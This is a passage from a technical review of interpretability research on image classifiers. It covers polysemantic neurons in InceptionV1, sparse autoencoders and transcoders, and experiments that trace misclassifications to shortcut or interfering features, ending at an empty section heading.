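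Colin and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to find features, and asked people to click where a feature would appear in a new image. The score was 80.3 for a small supervised vision transformer and 86 for one twice as wide. This compares only two networks, and a feature that people can locate may still overlap with others.

### Controls that would make the test informative

A useful experiment would vary width while keeping depth, data and any pretraining the same. Each width would need several random seeds and its own tuning of the learning rate and regularization, so that narrow networks don't fail just because they are harder to train. The experiment should also record training error for each group. If a wide network fits every exception in training but fails on new ones, memorization is a likely explanation.

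The experimenter would also have to measure crowding at each width: the effective number of dimensions, the number of features active per image, and the overlap between the relevant directions. Without these measurements, they couldn't tell whether a flat error rate meant that interference was unimportant or that extra width hadn't reduced it.

Refitting the readout on balanced images would show whether each network had learned the true feature. If refitting fails in the narrow network but succeeds in the wide one, the wide network may have learned a feature that the narrow one lacked, or represented the feature in a form that is easier to read out.

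Some networks should train on data in which the cue doesn't predict the label. If errors still fall with width in these networks, that shortcut can't be causing them, although better features could explain the drop. It would also help to vary superposition at a fixed width. Liu and colleagues did this in their toy network with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and found that stronger decay left fewer features in superposition. But in the vision transformers of Stevinson and colleagues, stronger weight decay reduced the effective number of dimensions, which could increase crowding. An experimenter would therefore have to measure whether weight decay increases or reduces superposition in the classifier being tested.

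Error rates alone could still fail to show whether width reduces errors caused by interference, because a wide network may correct some of a narrow network's mistakes and make new ones. The most direct check is to take the images that only the narrow network gets wrong and split the narrow network's class scores into contributions from individual features. If interference caused those errors, the wrong class's advantage should come from features whose overlap with that class didn't help in training, and those features should contribute less to it in the wider network.

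## Neurons with several meanings in InceptionV1

Researchers have to know what a network's features are before they can work out how much each one contributed to a wrong answer. InceptionV1 is well suited to this work because the Circuits project, an open collaboration that published in Distill, spent thousands of hours studying its neurons.

### Curve detectors and car detectors

The project understood the curve detectors in mixed3b, an early layer, better than any other neurons. The article *Curve Detectors* describes ten of them. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it, regardless of brightness, texture or color.

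In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

- Images generated to activate a neuron contain curves.
- The ImageNet pictures that activate it strongly contain curves at the expected orientation.
- It responds to artificial curves but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- As a picture rotates, one neuron's response fades and the response of the neuron for the next orientation grows.
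- The weights leading into the neuron form a recognizable rule for finding curves.
- Later neurons use its output to detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
- When the researchers set the weights by hand to follow that rule, the result behaved much like the original.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" does not rule out that a curve detector could have a rare second trigger. Neuron 55 in block 4e clearly has more than one trigger, as it responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. Such neurons make a network hard to analyze because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight represents 25 possible connections.

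Olah and colleagues also traced how one group of mixed neurons forms. A neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, and has no pure car detector of its own. Olah and colleagues attribute this to superposition, which frees neurons for other tasks. They say that a later layer can still recover the dog feature accurately as long as dogs and cars don't appear together.

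That condition implies a prediction that can be tested on photographs of dogs in cars, but *Zoom In* reports no error rates for such pictures. It also doesn't report how much the car and dog directions overlap, so the two features may not interfere at all.

### Splitting neurons into features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) later let researchers look for features that no single neuron represents. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the network's first five layers, using dictionaries with two to eight times as many features as the neurons they covered.

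The Circuits project had described the curve neurons as together covering all orientations, but Gorton found gaps between them. Some features in the SAE for mixed3b closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves in the gaps. Gorton confirmed this with artificial curves of many orientations and sizes.

Some neurons with mixed responses also split into simpler parts. One neuron in the second layer, which the Circuits project could not categorize, split into features for brightness gradients, color contrast and edge-like patterns. A boundary detector that responded more strongly to boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

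The most detailed case is neuron 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation fell for the double-curve feature and rose for the single-curve features. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means the decomposition depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

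An SAE could split a neuron's meanings into separate features even without superposition, if the features don't interfere but their directions don't line up with the neurons. Showing superposition would require counting more real features than there are dimensions, or measuring how much the features' directions overlap. The dictionary size can't be used as that count, because Gorton chose it in advance.

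Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents the results as examples that seemed representative to Gorton, without trying to show this systematically. The results also cover only part of the two later layers. From mixed3a onward, InceptionV1 processes each layer in parallel branches with different filter sizes, and Gorton trained on one branch in mixed3a and one in mixed3b. Later experiments showed that many features spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature in mixed3b had only about 80% of its positive weight on the branch Gorton studied. The features in the paper are still valid, but others remain hidden.

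### Closer to the class scores

Many layers separate mixed3b from the output, so it is hard to trace a wrong label to a confusion between two curves there. Features in mixed5b, the last layer before the readout, are more useful for explaining errors because a researcher could read each feature's effect on each class directly from the weights.

Gorton's paper includes a preliminary run on mixed5b, in which most features were spread across branches. Gorton also explored the layer in a 2024 blog post. According to *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025), Gorton found interpretable features behind polysemantic neurons in that post and traced a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b.

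Bozoukov's own work covers the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. The SAEs had 16 dictionary items for every dimension and could use 32 at a time. In mixed4b, the branch with the largest filters mostly contained features for animals in particular poses or positions, such as facing left. In mixed4d and mixed4e, that branch had features for particular species. Bozoukov also traced a path from left-facing and right-facing animals in one layer to animal faces in the next, then to fluffy white dogs and dog legs.

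These dictionaries probably represent backgrounds poorly. Most positions in a picture show background and produce small activations, so Bozoukov saved computing time by training only on the ten positions with the largest activations in each image. Gorton also sampled large activations more often. This sampling is reasonable for studying animals and curves, but shortcut errors are most likely to involve features for grass, sand or water.

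Neither researcher measured classification errors. Bozoukov's SAEs cover the layer that contains neuron 55, but the paper doesn't show how they split that neuron into features or whether its response to cars ever affects how the network classifies a cat.

### Causes other than superposition

A neuron can have several meanings even in a layer with enough neurons to give each feature its own. The simplest cause is that feature directions do not line up with neuron axes, as described earlier.

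Training can also give one neuron several meanings by accident. Suppose a neuron's random starting weights make it respond slightly to both cats and cars. If both responses reduce the loss a little, training may strengthen both, even though another neuron could have represented one of them. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) names two causes unrelated to capacity, noise during training and L1 regularization, which is a penalty that pushes values toward zero. The only work it cites for this is a 1995 paper on training with noise, so the claim needs better evidence.

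Noise can also make it useful to spread each feature over several neurons. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, studied dropout, a training method that switches off a random share D of the neurons. Let C be the amount of information a layer can carry without noise. If the network stores everything without redundancy, the amount that survives N dropout layers is about

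C(1 − D)^N

If it uses a redundant code that can correct the damage, the amount is about

C(1 − D)

With 20% dropout and five layers, these are 33% and 80% of C. Under the redundant code, each neuron looks polysemantic because it helps represent several features, even though the layer holds less information than it could. A polysemantic neuron can therefore also be a sign of spare capacity.

Marshall and Kirchner trained networks to compress and reconstruct images, with dropout rates of up to 80%. Higher rates generally concentrated the activations in fewer directions, which is a sign of redundancy. Marshall and Kirchner didn't count the neurons with several meanings, so their experiment supports the link between noise and redundancy better than the link between redundancy and such neurons.

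### Scoring how mixed a neuron is

Gupta and Kumar propose a polysemanticity index that doesn't depend on a person's impression of a few pictures. They collect the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most, convert them into vectors with CLIP, and group the vectors into two to five clusters. Three scores describe the result:

- S measures how well separated the clusters are.
- Q measures how well they match the images' class labels.
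- D measures how clearly a short text description fits each cluster.

They rescale each score so that 0.5 is the level expected by chance and values near 1 mean a strong effect. The index is the product of the three rescaled scores, so a neuron at chance level on all three has an index of 0.5³ = 0.125.

Gupta and Kumar applied the index to a ResNet-50, not InceptionV1. A randomly chosen neuron from the network's last stage had a higher index than a randomly chosen baseline score 98.7% of the time, compared with 94.0% for the stage before. Neurons in the last stage also tended to have a higher index than those in the stage before, which Gupta and Kumar attribute partly to superposition. But the index is also higher when clusters match class labels and have clear names. Later layers represent whole objects and their parts, so they could have a higher index without having more superposition.

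The chance baseline for S also has a problem. Gupta and Kumar say they made it by rotating all the patch vectors together, which they say destroys the cluster structure. Rotation preserves the distances between vectors, so the clusters should be just as well separated and S should stay near 0.5. But they report that S alone perfectly separates last-stage neurons from the baseline. Either the code differs from the paper's description, or a flaw in the calculation produced the result.

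The ranking of individual neurons is unstable too. When the researchers used 30 patches instead of 50, the new ranking had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the old one. Replacing the text model changed the D scores even more, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.21 with the old ones.

They also tested whether the clusters cause a neuron's response. For ten neurons with a high index, they replaced the patch that activated each neuron most with another patch. Activation rose by an average of 0.15 on their scale when the new patch came from the same cluster, and fell when it came from the neuron's other cluster or from an unrelated neuron.

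The drop for the other cluster is unexpected, because a neuron that responds strongly to both cat faces and car fronts should stay highly active when a car front replaces a cat face. Perhaps the new patch clashed with the rest of the picture, or the neuron responded much more to one cluster than the other. The test also measured only the neuron's activation, so it doesn't show whether any of these changes affected the network's classification.

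### Do mixed neurons go with wrong answers?

None of these studies of neurons measured misclassification, but *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) came closer to doing so. It examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes such as corridors and swimming holes.

For each neuron, they searched for a logical formula that described when it was active, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They scored each formula by

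IoU = (area where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (area where at least one of these holds)

A perfect description has an IoU of 1. The average IoU was 0.059 for single terms and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten terms. The researchers inspected 128 neurons and their formulas by hand and judged that 69% had a coherent meaning and 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

They also measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activated each neuron. Accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with a higher IoU. The correlation was 0.31, so IoU accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between neurons.

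This correlation doesn't show that polysemantic neurons cause errors, because IoU measures how well a formula fits a neuron's activations, not how many meanings the neuron has. A neuron that responded to all cats and cars and nothing else would have a perfect IoU with the formula "cat OR car". A neuron with one clear meaning can have a low IoU if the dataset has no word for that meaning. For example, Mu and Andreas found a detector of vertical rails whose best short description was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The correlation might also arise because neurons for well-labeled objects are active in scenes that are easy to recognize.

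In a language model that judged whether one sentence followed from another, the correlation was −0.60. The neurons that were easiest to describe followed crude rules, such as predicting a contradiction whenever the word "nobody" appeared. So a neuron that is easy to understand can still contribute to errors, including shortcut errors.

Mu and Andreas then used the formulas to build misleading pictures by hand. A neuron that supports the answer "swimming hole" responds to water that isn't blue. When they made the water in a picture blue, the ResNet-18 and several other networks changed their answer to "grotto". Because the networks all made the same change, Mu and Andreas suspect a bias in the shared training data.

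Another neuron contributes to the prediction "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos. Adding an igloo to a picture of a corridor changed the ResNet-18's prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". The change did not have this effect on the other networks, so Mu and Andreas consider it specific to that model.

The igloo is the best candidate for an interference error among these examples, since nothing suggests that igloos appeared with clean rooms in training. But the neuron may detect bright white surfaces, which igloos and clean rooms share. The other networks also had different architectures and may have used other cues for clean rooms. One hand-picked picture can't show how often a neuron's second meaning causes errors.

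### A baseball in a picture of a whale

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) recorded InceptionV1's activations at one random position in each of a million training images. They averaged similar activations and generated a picture to represent each average. The resulting map shows patterns across many neurons rather than single neurons.

"Activation Atlas" compared the patterns that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark". One of the shark patterns looked like the red stitching on a baseball, and it also supported several kinds of ball, most strongly "baseball". The paper concluded that the same detector responds to stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. It tested this by pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The network classified the photograph as "great white shark" when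 the baseball was small and as "baseball" when it was larger.

In a blog post for Google, Carter (2019) describes this as a hint that the network took a shortcut. The training images of sharks presumably didn't include baseballs, but they did include jagged red and white patterns, in the sharks' mouths. If the network has a single coarse feature for such patterns, the answer "shark" is a feature-reliance error, because the feature is too general to distinguish a mouth from a ball.

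The effect of the baseball's size fits this explanation. Suppose a feature of strength s gives these scores:

- Grey whale: 9
- Great white shark: 8 + s
- Baseball: 5s

The shark score starts high because the picture already shows open water. At s = 0, the answer is "grey whale". At s = 1.5, the shark score is 9.5 and the baseball score is 7.5, so the answer is "great white shark". At s = 3, the scores are 11 and 15, so the answer is "baseball". A separate stitching feature whose direction overlapped with the shark readout could produce the same scores, so these results don't rule out interference.

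The resemblance between the two patterns makes a coarse feature more likely, because superposition could pair any two features that rarely appear together, whether or not they look alike. Carter and colleagues found a similar case, a detector for steam locomotives that also responded to the metal air tanks of scuba divers. They call detectors that react to different but similar-looking things "multi-use". But they found these cases by looking at pictures, which makes visual resemblances easier to notice than unrelated pairings. Neuron 55 is different, since Olah and colleagues found nothing that cat faces and car fronts have in common.

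Carter and colleagues also found that adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan pushed the answer toward "wok", though less effectively than their other patches. The noodles seem to be an ordinary learned cue, and the researchers suspect that the training set showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans.

The researchers tested ten patches of this kind, each on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two out of five images, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. The changes were too common to be flukes, but these rates are for altered pictures and don't measure how often such confusions occur in ordinary photographs.

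### The missing experiment

An experimenter could use neuron 55 to test directly whether a second meaning causes errors. They would compare the classifier's errors on photographs of cats with a car front in view and photographs of cats beside objects that don't activate the neuron. The second group is needed because any extra object can distract a classifier. An answer that correctly names the visible car shouldn't count as an error.

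If the error rate is higher when a car is present, the next step is to remove only the car's effect on the neuron. In an SAE trained on the whole layer, feature i contributes f_i d_{i,55} to the neuron's activation, where f_i is the feature's strength and d_{i,55} is the entry for neuron 55 in its direction. The experimenter would replace the activation h_55 with

h_55 − f_car d_{car,55}

and run the remaining layers. This preserves the neuron's response to the cat and leaves the car feature unchanged in all other neurons. Deleting the whole neuron would remove useful information about the cat, and deleting the whole car feature would also remove evidence the network needs to recognize cars.

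If the neuron's second meaning causes the errors, removing the car component should reduce them, but removing a component of the same size from an unrelated feature should not. Measuring the training loss with and without the car component, as in the deletion test for interference weights, would then help distinguish feature-reliance errors from interference errors.

The tools for this exist. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding features in vision models with SAEs and testing them through controlled experiments. The photographs may be harder to obtain. The experimenter would need about 2,900 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 20% to 23% at the usual significance level. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, and few of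 those of cats are likely to show a cat next to a car.

The ablation step needs fewer photographs because it compares the network's answers to the same picture before and after the ablation. Ablating one neuron may still change few answers, so the experimenter should test many polysemantic neurons and choose them before looking at any errors.

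## Tracing wrong predictions to sparse features

The proposed experiment on neuron 55 starts from a neuron and looks for errors, while other studies start from a wrong answer or a known bias and look for the features that cause it.

Most of this work concerns vision transformers, which keep a vector of activations for each patch of an image. Each layer adds to these vectors in two steps. Attention moves information between patches, and then a small network called an MLP processes each patch separately. The running total is called the residual stream.

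### Reading connections from the weights

A cross-layer transcoder imitates a transformer's MLPs with sparse features. A feature found in one layer can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. Chen and colleagues write this as

**z**_l = φ(E_l **x**_l)

**ŷ**_l = D_{1→l} **z**_1 + … + D_{l→l} **z**_l

Here **x**_l is the input to the MLP in layer l, **z**_l holds the strengths of that layer's features, and φ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training adjusts the weights E and D so that **ŷ**_l is close to the MLP's real output while few features are active. Chen and colleagues used a dictionary of 6,144 features, with about 35 active at a time.

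The trained transcoder's weights show how strongly any feature s affects a later feature t. The raw weight, which is the same for every image, is the dot product of what s writes into the layers between them and what t reads. The corrected weight, which is meant to reduce interference, is the raw weight times the share of inputs on which both features are active.

Multiplying a raw weight by the fraction of inputs on which both features are active can change which connection ranks higher. A raw weight of 2.0 between features that are active together on 0.1% of inputs becomes 0.002, while a raw weight of 0.1 between features that are active together on 20% of inputs becomes 0.02, which is ten times larger.

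CLIP's fall in accuracy from 0.60 to 0.22, described earlier, came from a test of three networks. The other two were DINO, which was trained on images without labels, and a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. The table shows accuracy after the researchers set each class's ten top-ranked features to their average activation.

| | Intact | Ranked by corrected weight | Ranked by raw weight | Ranked by joint activity alone | Random features |
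|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Trained on labels | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The corrected weights identified the most important features in all three networks, though the advantage over raw weights was only five points for DINO. Removing random features raised CLIP's accuracy by six points, more than chance should produce if the researchers used all 50 validation photographs of each class. Harmful interference could explain the gain, but so could a slight difference in how the baseline was measured.

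Chen and colleagues therefore treat interference as noise to filter out and don't measure whether it causes wrong answers. Their transcoder also approximates only the MLPs, so it reflects the effects of attention only indirectly.

### Telling a shortcut from interference

Chen and colleagues search for shortcuts automatically, starting from the feature with the most influence on a class score. Their search flags earlier features that have a large weight toward that feature but little joint activity with it in pictures of the class. As noted above, their correction treats this same pattern as interference.

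They define a spurious cue as one that the model relies on but that rarely accompanies the class in an unbiased setting. That covers only half of what makes a shortcut. The cue must also have been common enough in training to be useful, whereas an interfering feature need not have accompanied the class at all. Separating the two takes one count from the training data and another from elsewhere. For a feature with a large weight toward a class, the likely readings are:

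| | Often with the class elsewhere | Rarely with the class elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Often with the class in training** | A valid cue, or a shortcut that other datasets share | A shortcut |
| **Rarely with the class in training** | Possible interference that now affects many pictures | Possible interference, or a valid but rare cue |

Chen and colleagues pooled pictures from ImageNet and two other datasets into a single count. Suppose a cue appears in 30% of a class's training pictures and 2% of an equal number of pictures from elsewhere. Its pooled figure is 16%, the same as for a cue that appears in 16% of both sets, although only the first cue fits the pattern of a shortcut. Counting each dataset separately would be a simple improvement.

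The search can also miss shortcuts. Chen and colleagues label a feature "causal" if it has a large weight and often accompanies the class. A feature for the water under ducks would probably meet both conditions in all three datasets, but a classifier that relied on it could still misclassify a duck in a field.

Their two examples, graffiti and bird feeders, match shortcuts that Neuhaus and colleagues had already found, so the method can recover known shortcuts. The researchers don't report how many of the features their method flags are false alarms, and a person still has to look at pictures to name each feature.

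### The gain on Waterbirds

Chen and colleagues report an 11.0% gain on Waterbirds over SpLiCE, an earlier method in which a person picks background concepts such as "bamboo" and "forest" to remove from CLIP's last layer. The table gives accuracy on the two groups they tested.

| Features removed | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Concepts chosen by hand (SpLiCE) | 0.97 | 0.60 |
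| Features from a standard SAE | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Features from a newer type of SAE | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Transcoder features | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Random active features | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Both groups have land backgrounds, so a general shift toward the answer "waterbird" could produce part of the gain. Removing random features in this experiment caused a similar shift toward "landbird", which raised accuracy for landbirds and lowered it for waterbirds. A test on landbirds on water is missing. Accuracy there should rise if the edit removed the background cue, and fall if it only made "waterbird" a more likely answer.

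The method may also remove features of the birds themselves, because it deletes features that mattered on only one of the two backgrounds. In the standard training set, about 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with about 2% of those on land. A feature for a duck's bill could therefore appear only in the water set, and the method would delete it as background.

The link built into the dataset is the expected cause of the original errors, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether interference contributed to them.

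### Removing a single feature

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, traced predictions through the residual stream instead of the MLPs. They trained SAEs on every layer of three transformers and labeled 6,600 of the resulting features by hand. To estimate how much an earlier feature u affects a class score m through a later feature d, they calculated

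I(u→d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where u′ is the median strength of feature u across the dataset. The first two factors are the rates at which m changes with d and d changes with u. Starting from the last layer, they kept the few most important features, then the features in the layer before that most affected those, and so on back to the start. The result is called a circuit.

They tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs by replacing all other features with their median values. Across circuit sizes, the circuits preserved an average of 94.1% of the class score in the transformer trained on labels, compared with 61.4% for circuits made of neurons and 30.2% for random features. The evidence for the links within the circuits was weaker. Removing the chosen features in one layer reduced the activity of the chosen features in later layers by an average of 54.5%, compared with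 35.6% for random circuits.

For a photograph of a freight car with graffiti, the circuit showed three features feeding the network's "freight car" feature: graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers removed the graffiti feature, along with one misleading feature in each of six other classes. The network then scored real members of a class above pictures that showed only the misleading cue 90.4% of the time, up from 85.4%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.1 points. The method of Neuhaus and colleagues, which analyzes all of a class's training images, reached 91.7%, so removing one feature per class achieved about four-fifths of that gain.

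This is good evidence that the features carry much of the misleading signal. But Kim and colleagues chose classes with known shortcuts and photographs that contained the cue, and they picked out the misleading feature by eye. They also didn't remove an unrelated feature for comparison.

The analysis doesn't address interference. The formula for I(u→d) would give the same value whether training favored the link from graffiti to "freight car" or the two directions overlapped by accident. The reason to call the link a shortcut comes from the dataset rather than the circuit, since ImageNet's freight cars often have graffiti on them.

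Removing one feature doesn't always change a classifier's predictions. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) set each of eight features to zero in an aircraft classifier, and no prediction changed.

### Editing individual patches

Stevens and colleagues edit features patch by patch. An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, so replacing them with its output would change more than the chosen feature. To avoid this, they save the reconstruction error, change one feature's strength from f_i to f_i′, and add the error back. Everything else cancels, leaving

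**x**′ = **x** + (f_i′ − f_i) **d**_i

where **d**_i is the feature's direction. The rest of the network then runs on **x**′.

In one example, CLIP with a trained readout correctly labeled a photograph of a blue jay. The researchers selected the bird's wing and found, among the SAE's 24,576 features, one that was active on blue feathers. Suppressing this feature changed the label to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without blue plumage. This shows that the blue feathers contributed to the correct label. Researchers could use the same method on a misclassified image by suppressing the feature they suspect caused the error and checking whether the label changes.

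In another example, Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach picture. The network, a version of DINO that classifies each patch, then labeled the sand "earth, ground" or "water", while the labels of the other patches hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the features are independent in practice, even though their directions are not exactly at right angles.

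That conclusion is directly relevant to interference, but the test behind it is weak. If suppression means setting the feature to zero, suppressing the sand feature can't directly change a patch of sky where it was already inactive, however much the directions for sand and sky overlap. A better test would use patches where both features are active and measure how suppressing one changes the reading of the other. Stevens and colleagues mostly present selected examples and don't report how much the feature directions overlap.

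### Hair color, backgrounds and written words in CLIP

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) suppressed SAE features to improve CLIP on three tasks with misleading cues. On CelebA they reversed the usual task, removing features for blond hair to improve gender classification. On Waterbirds they removed features for land and water. The third task was to resist typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture to make CLIP give that answer. Performance improved on all three tasks, and suppressing features in the middle layers worked best.

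They also measured how many features can control the model's answer. In one late layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features (11%) had a strong and focused effect on CLIP's probabilities over a list of about 5,000 words. Features controlled about 550 of the words in a sample, compared with about 50 for neurons. The remaining features may do nothing, work only in combination, or represent something that no word on the list describes.

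*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) leaves CelebA out of its tests because CLIP showed no significant gender bias on it when used without further training. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses CelebA to compare ways of choosing and removing SAE features. An improvement on CelebA may therefore reflect a generally better classifier more than the removal of a shortcut.

Typographic attacks have a much clearer effect. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that large written words changed the model's answer in 39.1% of cases, and that adjusting the responsible circuit cut this to 2.8%. For small words, the rate fell from 39.4% to 1.6%. The edits slightly reduced accuracy on clean pictures. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) takes a similar approach with a sparse transcoder trained on ImageNet, and its tests include real photographs of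 objects with sticky notes.

Interference is unlikely to be the main cause of these errors. The word "tiger" tends to push the answer toward "tiger", and other words push it toward the classes they name. If the direction for written text overlapped with the class directions by accident, a word could push the answer toward any class. CLIP was trained to match pictures with text, and learning what visible words mean helps with that task. The errors are therefore best understood as feature-reliance errors.

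For the other two tasks, Joseph and colleagues didn't consider interference, and it is hard to estimate from their results. Their SAEs had 300 to 700 active features per patch in a version of CLIP whose layers have 768 dimensions. By the earlier formula √(k/m), that many features of equal strength would produce interference of 0.6 to 0.95, nearly as large as a true reading. For the 35 active features that Chen and colleagues chose for the same version of CLIP, the formula gives 0.21. Neither result measures actual interference, because the two tools describe different parts of the network and real features differ greatly in strength.

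### A jay labeled as a heron

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, examined a photograph of a jay that a classifier had labeled "little blue heron". Their method doesn't use an SAE. It explains a prediction with a short phrase, which it finds in four steps:

1. Learn a linear map from the classifier's activations to CLIP's, so that phrases can be compared with the picture.
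2. Use two other models to generate 130 candidate phrases about the predicted class.
3. For each phrase, find the direction in the classifier's activation space that most quickly makes the picture match the phrase better.
4. Measure how fast the predicted class's score rises along that direction, and report the phrase with the highest value.

For the jay, "wetland habitat" scored highest, at 0.0589. Two older methods chose "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which had slightly negative scores. Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that a spurious background correlation caused the error.

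For a classifier with a linear readout, the score is **w**_c · **v**, the overlap between the heron readout and the phrase's direction. A feature's contribution to an answer is that overlap times the feature's strength in the picture, which the score leaves out. The score therefore shows that more wetland would raise the classifier's heron score, but not that the wetland in this photograph had already raised it enough to cause the error.

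Yamauchi and colleagues also moved the activations along each direction in six steps and added up the changes in the classifier's confidence that the bird was a heron. The changes totaled 0.37 when they moved toward "wetland habitat" and 0.03 when they moved toward "bird in motion". Moving away from these directions gave totals of -1.03 and -0.77, respectively. Much of the drop from moving away may come from disturbing the activations, regardless of direction.

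The candidate phrases describe the predicted class, heron, and herons live in wetlands, so the list was likely to include a phrase about wetlands whatever had caused the error.

Several further measurements would be needed before calling this a shortcut:

- How active the wetland feature is in this photograph, and how much it adds to the heron score minus the jay score.
- How much other features add to the same difference. Many jays also have blue feathers, so plumage could explain the error without any help from the background.
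- How often wetlands appear in the training photographs of herons, jays and other birds. A few typical heron pictures don't provide this count.
- Whether the answer changes to "jay" when only the background changes, and whether an equally large edit elsewhere leaves it alone.
- Whether the classifier mislabels other jays in wetlands more often than jays in woods.
- Whether deleting the overlap between the wetland direction and the heron readout raises the training loss. If the loss stayed the same or fell, the overlap would count as interference.

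Yamauchi and colleagues didn't consider interference. A wetland direction that overlapped the heron readout by accident would receive the same score.

### False alarms on construction sites

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) is a more controlled study of errors in models that answer questions about pictures. It examines why two such models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, classify construction workers standing well away from an excavator as in danger from it. The models might fail to detect the worker or the excavator, fail to represent the distance between them, or represent everything correctly but answer "hazard" because they associate the combination of workers and excavators with danger.

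Zhou made 355 pairs of pictures by pasting the same worker near an excavator in one and far from it in the other. Qwen classified 74% of the far scenes as hazardous, and InternVL classified all of them as hazardous. Without the worker, Qwen's rate fell to 11%. Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's hazard score by 1.48, and moving that worker close to the excavator raised it by another 0.62.

Qwen's activations nevertheless contained at least some information about distance in the edited pictures. A linear readout trained on the activations could tell near scenes from far ones with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On unedited photographs, the readout did no better than guessing.

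The linear readout shows that the model represented distance, with the information spread over many features. The best single SAE feature for near versus far scored only 0.548, compared with 0.857 for the presence of a worker and 0.826 for an excavator. Someone who looked only for a "distance" feature might have blamed the errors on the model not representing distance.

Zhou also came closest to measuring interference. One direction in Qwen's activations separated false alarms from correct "safe" answers, and another separated near scenes from far ones. Their average overlap was 0.22, compared with about 0.02 for random directions in a layer of that width. Some overlap is expected even without crowding, since both directions point toward the answer "hazard". Removing either direction made the other distinction only slightly harder to read from the activations. Pushing the activations against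 the false-alarm direction raised the share of far scenes that Qwen called safe by just 0.3 percentage points.

These results give little support to the idea that this overlap causes the false alarms, but they don't rule out interference among the many features that make up each direction. Zhou attributes the errors to an association learned in training. The pattern of answers fits that explanation, but Zhou didn't check how often workers and excavators appeared together in scenes described as dangerous in the models' training data.

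## How reliable sparse autoencoders are as evidence

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a painted wall "freight car", and a researcher traces the error to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) item named "graffiti". This explanation is correct only if the item matches a feature that the classifier represents, fires (has a strength above zero) when that feature is present, and changes the answer when removed. An SAE can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. It could also be a poor measure of how much superposition a layer has, the subject of the dispute described earlier, and still find the cause of a single error.

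### Items that match but never fire

Researchers often count a feature as found if some dictionary item points in nearly the same direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether such items also fire. The test used a toy network with 32 features and eight dimensions, similar to the one Elhage and colleagues introduced. Each feature was absent from 95% of inputs. The network stored 22 features and dropped the ten least important.

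Bal trained SAEs with 128 items on the network's activations. A good SAE could use four items at a time, and a deliberately degraded one could use 13. Bal matched each of the 22 features to the item with the most similar direction, then checked whether that item fired on 500 inputs containing only that feature. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the matched items never fired, and in the good SAE, two never fired even though they pointed almost exactly along their features. Ablating an item that isn't firing changes nothing, so the test would wrongly suggest that the feature had no effect.

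The figure of 17 in 22 needs some care. Bal's abstract describes it as a share of the features whose match reached a cosine similarity of 0.90, but the paper identifies only one of the 17 as above that threshold. The degraded SAE was also an extreme case, because an average input contains only 1.6 features, and 13 items can reconstruct almost any point in eight dimensions without matching any of the features. When Bal retrained both SAEs with reproducible settings, 18 of 22 features passed the threshold in the degraded SAE, and 3 of those 18 had items that never fired. The good SAE again had 2 of 22.

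### Reading and steering

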